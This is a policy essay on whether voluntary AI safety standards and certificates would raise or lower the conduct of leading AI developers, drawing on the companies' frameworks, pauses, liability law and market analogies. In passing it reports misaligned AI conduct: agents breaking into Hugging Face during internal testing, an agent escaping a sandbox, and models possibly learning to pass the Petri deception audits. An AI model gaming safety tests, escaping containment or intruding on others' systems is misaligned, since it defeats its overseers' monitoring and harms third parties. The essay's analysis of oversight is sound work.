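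*Markets with Untraceable Goods of Unknown Quality* (McQuade, Salant and Winfree, 2009) models goods such as fruit and vegetables, whose producer the buyer can never identify. A careful grower improves the reputation of the whole crop, so its rivals share the reward. Minimum standards improve welfare in this model. AI customers know which developer they are buying from, but a frightening accident could make them distrust every developer. AI companies would then have part of the same problem as the growers.

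Job applicants may judge safety practices better than customers can. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) describes asking recruits who chose Anthropic because of a responsible practice to tell the companies they turned down why they did so. After a few recruits have done this, he says, other companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. If a standard then spread the practice to every company, Anthropic would need a new one to stand out to recruits, much as Ronnen's leader needs a better product.

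Amodei's account is one employer's description of its own success. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, likes the mechanism but suspects that some candidates may praise a practice because they want to fit in at Anthropic. He also thinks the "top" Anthropic is racing towards is still badly inadequate.

### The view that competition is already enough

Some people think competition already improves safety without any standard. Rinehart (2026), in *AI Has Been A Race to the Bottom, Towards Alignment*, argues that pressure to release new models has also created strong incentives to build better alignment tools. The main example is Petri, an AI auditor that tries to provoke deception, sabotage and other bad behaviour in realistic conversations with a model. A second model then scores the behaviour. These scores gave developers something to optimise, and misalignment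 fell substantially over 2025 at Anthropic, Google and OpenAI.

Rinehart draws on the political scientist Aaron Wildavsky, who thought that people discover what is safe largely by trying things and correcting mistakes. On this view, a committee that standardizes good practice too early could slow that discovery. The warning is reasonable for standards that prescribe particular methods, but it applies less to standards that require a developer to test its models and act on the results.

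The falling scores do not show that competition caused the improvement. Developers might have used Petri just as eagerly without close rivals, since a deceptive model is a nuisance to its own maker. The models may also have just learned to pass the tests. Competition probably helps most with faults that customers notice. Three months after Rinehart's essay, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during internal testing that customers could not see.

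Rinehart also concedes that the trend may not last as models become more capable, and calls xAI "a different story altogether". A market that improves three developers but not a fourth supports the case for a floor fairly well, because a floor is meant to reach the fourth.

### Safety frameworks that depend on rivals

Followers can also influence the leaders when the leaders' promises depend on what rivals do. In *Updating our Preparedness Framework* (April 2025), OpenAI said it "may adjust" its requirements if another leading developer releases a high-risk system "without comparable safeguards". It would first confirm that the risks had really changed, announce the adjustment publicly, and judge that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It would also keep its own safeguards "at a level more protective", which presumably means more protective than the rival's.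 Fortune (2025) reported criticism of the clause at the time, and OpenAI has been rewriting the framework since August 2026.

Anthropic once made a safety commitment that did not depend on what other developers did. According to GovAI, its original policy was to pause if it could not put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next level of danger. Anthropic dropped that commitment in February 2026. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports one executive's explanation that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

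The current policy separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of others from stricter recommendations for the whole industry. Anthropic writes of the recommendations that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally" because, it says, if one developer paused while others carried on without strong protections, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". Anthropic adds that this has not happened yet. Anthropic (2026) still listed the July version of the policy as current on 2 December.

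An appendix to the policy sets out three commitments that depend on competitors. Two concern "highly capable" models, which Anthropic defines as those that can fully automate AI research or dramatically speed it up.

| Situation | What the developer says it will do | Whether a higher floor would matter |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic alone has a highly capable model, or soon will | Delay as needed until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, for as long as it has a significant lead | Hardly, because this depends on the size of the lead |
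| Every competitor with such a model can make a strong argument of that kind | Match or exceed their protection, and delay until it does | Only if the floor were very high and covered all of them |
| A competitor has a much better safeguard that Anthropic could adopt as cheaply | Make "a significant effort" to match it, without necessarily delaying | No, because this depends on the best competitor |
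| A rival of OpenAI releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards | Possibly relax OpenAI's own requirements | Only if the floor matched OpenAI's safeguards and covered every such rival |

### Whether a floor would remove the excuse

A modest floor can limit how far a leader relaxes its safeguards, even when it doesn't stop the leader from relaxing them. Suppose OpenAI's protection against misuse scores 80 on some scale, a rival scores 20, and a standard lifts the rival to 40. The rival would still lack comparable safeguards, so OpenAI could still invoke the clause, but its relaxed safeguards would have to stay above 40 instead of 20.

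Coverage is a harder problem, because one careless rival could trigger the clause. If five rivals each have a 90 per cent chance of adopting the standard, and they decide independently, the chance that all five adopt it is 0.9⁵, or about 59 per cent. The developers least likely to adopt a voluntary standard are also the ones whose conduct could trigger the clause.

A standard might help more with evidence. Anthropic's second commitment requires strong evidence about every relevant competitor, and the company admits that it often won't have enough information to tell which situation it is in. Outside audits against common criteria could supply some of that evidence. Anthropic suggests that standards bodies and auditors might review developers' safety arguments until governments do. These reviewers would have to judge whether the arguments were sound.

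A higher floor has a more direct effect through another part of Anthropic's policy. Anthropic may defend a decision partly by arguing that its models add little to the danger that other developers' models already pose, which it calls marginal risk analysis. When this argument plays a major role, the company's board and its separate Long-Term Benefit Trust must both approve the risk report. The argument gets weaker as other developers' models become safer. For example, a sixth model that gives criminals dangerous help may add little risk if five others already do, but it adds a great deal if those five reliably refuse.

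### Slowing down in November 2026

Developers compete on speed as well as safeguards, and the two leading ones both addressed speed at the end of November 2026. Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve security and alignment. No incident had prompted the delay. Anthropic had also paused the general release of new advanced models (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*).

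*Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei calling six weeks "very substantial" because American developers are rarely more than a few months apart and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. If "a few months" means three, Anthropic risked nearly half of a typical lead over its American rivals and between an eighth and a quarter of its lead over Chinese ones.

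OpenAI made its proposal for common limits on the same day. Stanciuc (2026) had reported a similar call from Jakub Pachocki a week earlier, in *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that OpenAI argued shared rules would keep cautious developers from being left behind. OpenAI said it had paused training and testing of its most capable models in September, "at a real competitive cost", after an agent escaped from a sandbox. The first limit would depend on whether people can still monitor what the models do. Constantin notes that OpenAI did not say where that limit should be, who would check that developers kept to it, or what would happen to those that didn't.

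By their own accounts, both companies gave something up without waiting for their rivals. This is some evidence against the idea that careless followers leave a leader no choice. But both pauses were temporary, and both companies asked for rules that would bind others too.

An ordinary safety standard would not supply those rules. A developer can test its models, secure its weights and report its incidents while building the next model as fast as it can. If a standard forced a follower to spend four extra weeks on testing, a leader that already runs those tests would have four weeks to spare, which it could use for safety work or to extend its lead. A common way of measuring capability would be more useful for an agreement on pace. In September, OpenAI's *Building standards for the next phase of AI* called for such measurements.

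Better practice among American followers would also not resolve the leaders' concern about China. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, welcomes Amodei's essay as a step in the right direction but thinks that reducing the risk to a very low level would take many years of slower progress. America's lead is much shorter than that, so Lifland expects an international agreement to be necessary.

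### When the minimum becomes the target

A floor could also make the leaders worse. A safety team has a harder time arguing for more testing money once the company can say it meets the recognised standard. The effect is stronger if customers see only whether a company passed. Suppose a leader scores 80, a rival scores 30, and a certificate requires 50. Once the rival improves to 50, both can advertise the same certificate, and the leader's extra 30 points don't help it attract customers who check only the certificate.

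The leading developers have so far kept separate documents for what the law requires. In May 2026 OpenAI (2026) published a Frontier Governance Framework explaining how it meets emerging legal requirements in California and Europe. It kept its Preparedness Framework for a wider set of practices, including some that go beyond the law. Anthropic does much the same. Keeping the documents separate prevents the legal minimum from replacing more ambitious commitments on paper, but it also lets a company weaken the voluntary document without breaking the law.

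Anthropic did weaken its policy, five months after California's governor signed SB 53. The company blamed competitors who were not bound by similar promises. If that explanation is right, the floor was too low or too narrow, and a stronger one might have helped Anthropic keep its commitment. But a company's account of its own motives is weak evidence, and the timing might suggest that Anthropic had come to treat the new floor as a target. The law's penalties for broken promises also give developers a reason to promise less.

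In one study, ISO 14001 seems to have improved compliance even at American factories with perfect records, which is some evidence that good performers don't necessarily slacken. But neither that study nor the one on Responsible Care followed firms far above the standard, so we can infer little from them about a company like Anthropic.

### Compliance as a defence in court

Meeting a standard could also weaken the leaders' incentives if it protected them from lawsuits. The classic American case on this question arose in March 1928, when a storm off New Jersey sank two coal barges that the tugs *T.J. Hooper* and *Montrose* were towing up the Atlantic coast. Radio forecasts had warned of the weather, and other tugs took shelter, but these two had no working radio receivers. Their owner could point out that most tug companies did not supply them.

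In 1932 a federal appeals court upheld the finding that the tugs were unseaworthy. A good receiver cost little and could have saved the barges. Judge Learned Hand wrote that an entire industry may be too slow to adopt new and available devices, and that for some precautions "even their universal disregard will not excuse their omission". American courts still generally treat common practice as evidence of reasonable care, but not as conclusive proof. Medicine is a partial exception, because courts often let the profession's own custom define reasonable care.

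The difference could affect whether a leading developer takes an extra precaution. Suppose the precaution costs $3 million a year and removes a 1 per cent annual chance of paying $500 million in damages. It saves $5 million a year on average, so the company has a financial reason to take it. If complying with a standard that omits the precaution would defeat half of such claims, the precaution would save only $2.5 million a year, less than it costs. If compliance were a complete defence, the precaution would save nothing.

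Under the *T.J. Hooper* rule, a developer could not excuse the lack of a cheap safeguard by pointing to a weak standard. Monitoring the reasoning of agents during internal tests might be such a safeguard, because OpenAI already did this in much of its other work before the Hugging Face break-in. Even if no standard required monitoring, a court could ask why the company had not also used it in those tests.

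Legislators can override the rule by shielding firms that comply from liability. Amodei opposes this, writing that "Simply complying with AI legislation should not protect AI companies from liability." Mowshowitz quotes this passage and agrees, adding that lawsuits are vital but not enough. Amodei also wants any federal law to be a floor that states can exceed.

Protection in court is one of the few rewards that might persuade a laggard to adopt a voluntary standard, but it would also reduce a leader's reason to exceed it. One compromise would be to let compliance count in a developer's favour only for the hazards that the standard covers. The injured party could still show that a reasonable developer would have done more. Laggards would gain less from this than from full protection, but leaders could still be held liable where the standard is weak.

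### Certificates that reassure too much

A certificate can also increase risk by encouraging people to rely on a system more than they should. If a standard cuts a product's failure rate by 20 per cent, and customers respond by using the product 30 per cent more, total failures rise by 4 per cent (0.8 × 1.3 = 1.04). Customers may still be better off, because they get more use from it. But they may also stop checking its answers, and then more of the failures will do damage.

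The leaders have the most to gain from this kind of trust, since they sell the most widely used models. People could easily read a certificate for how a company manages risk as a certificate that its models are safe. Suppose Anthropic passed a management audit one year and again the next, after releasing a much stronger model. The certificate would look the same both times, although METR's main reason for reassurance, that the models had limited capability, might no longer hold.

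Governments could make the same mistake and put off stronger rules. So far the White House accord has not led every legislator to do so, since members of Congress were still proposing bills to regulate advanced AI in December. But a company that opposes those bills can now point to the auditors it has promised to hire.

Clearer certificates would reduce some of this misplaced trust. For example, an AWS customer who uses a service outside the company's ISO/IEC 42001 certificate should know that the audit did not cover it. A certificate could state on its first page which systems the auditor examined, on what date, and whether the audit included models the company used only internally.
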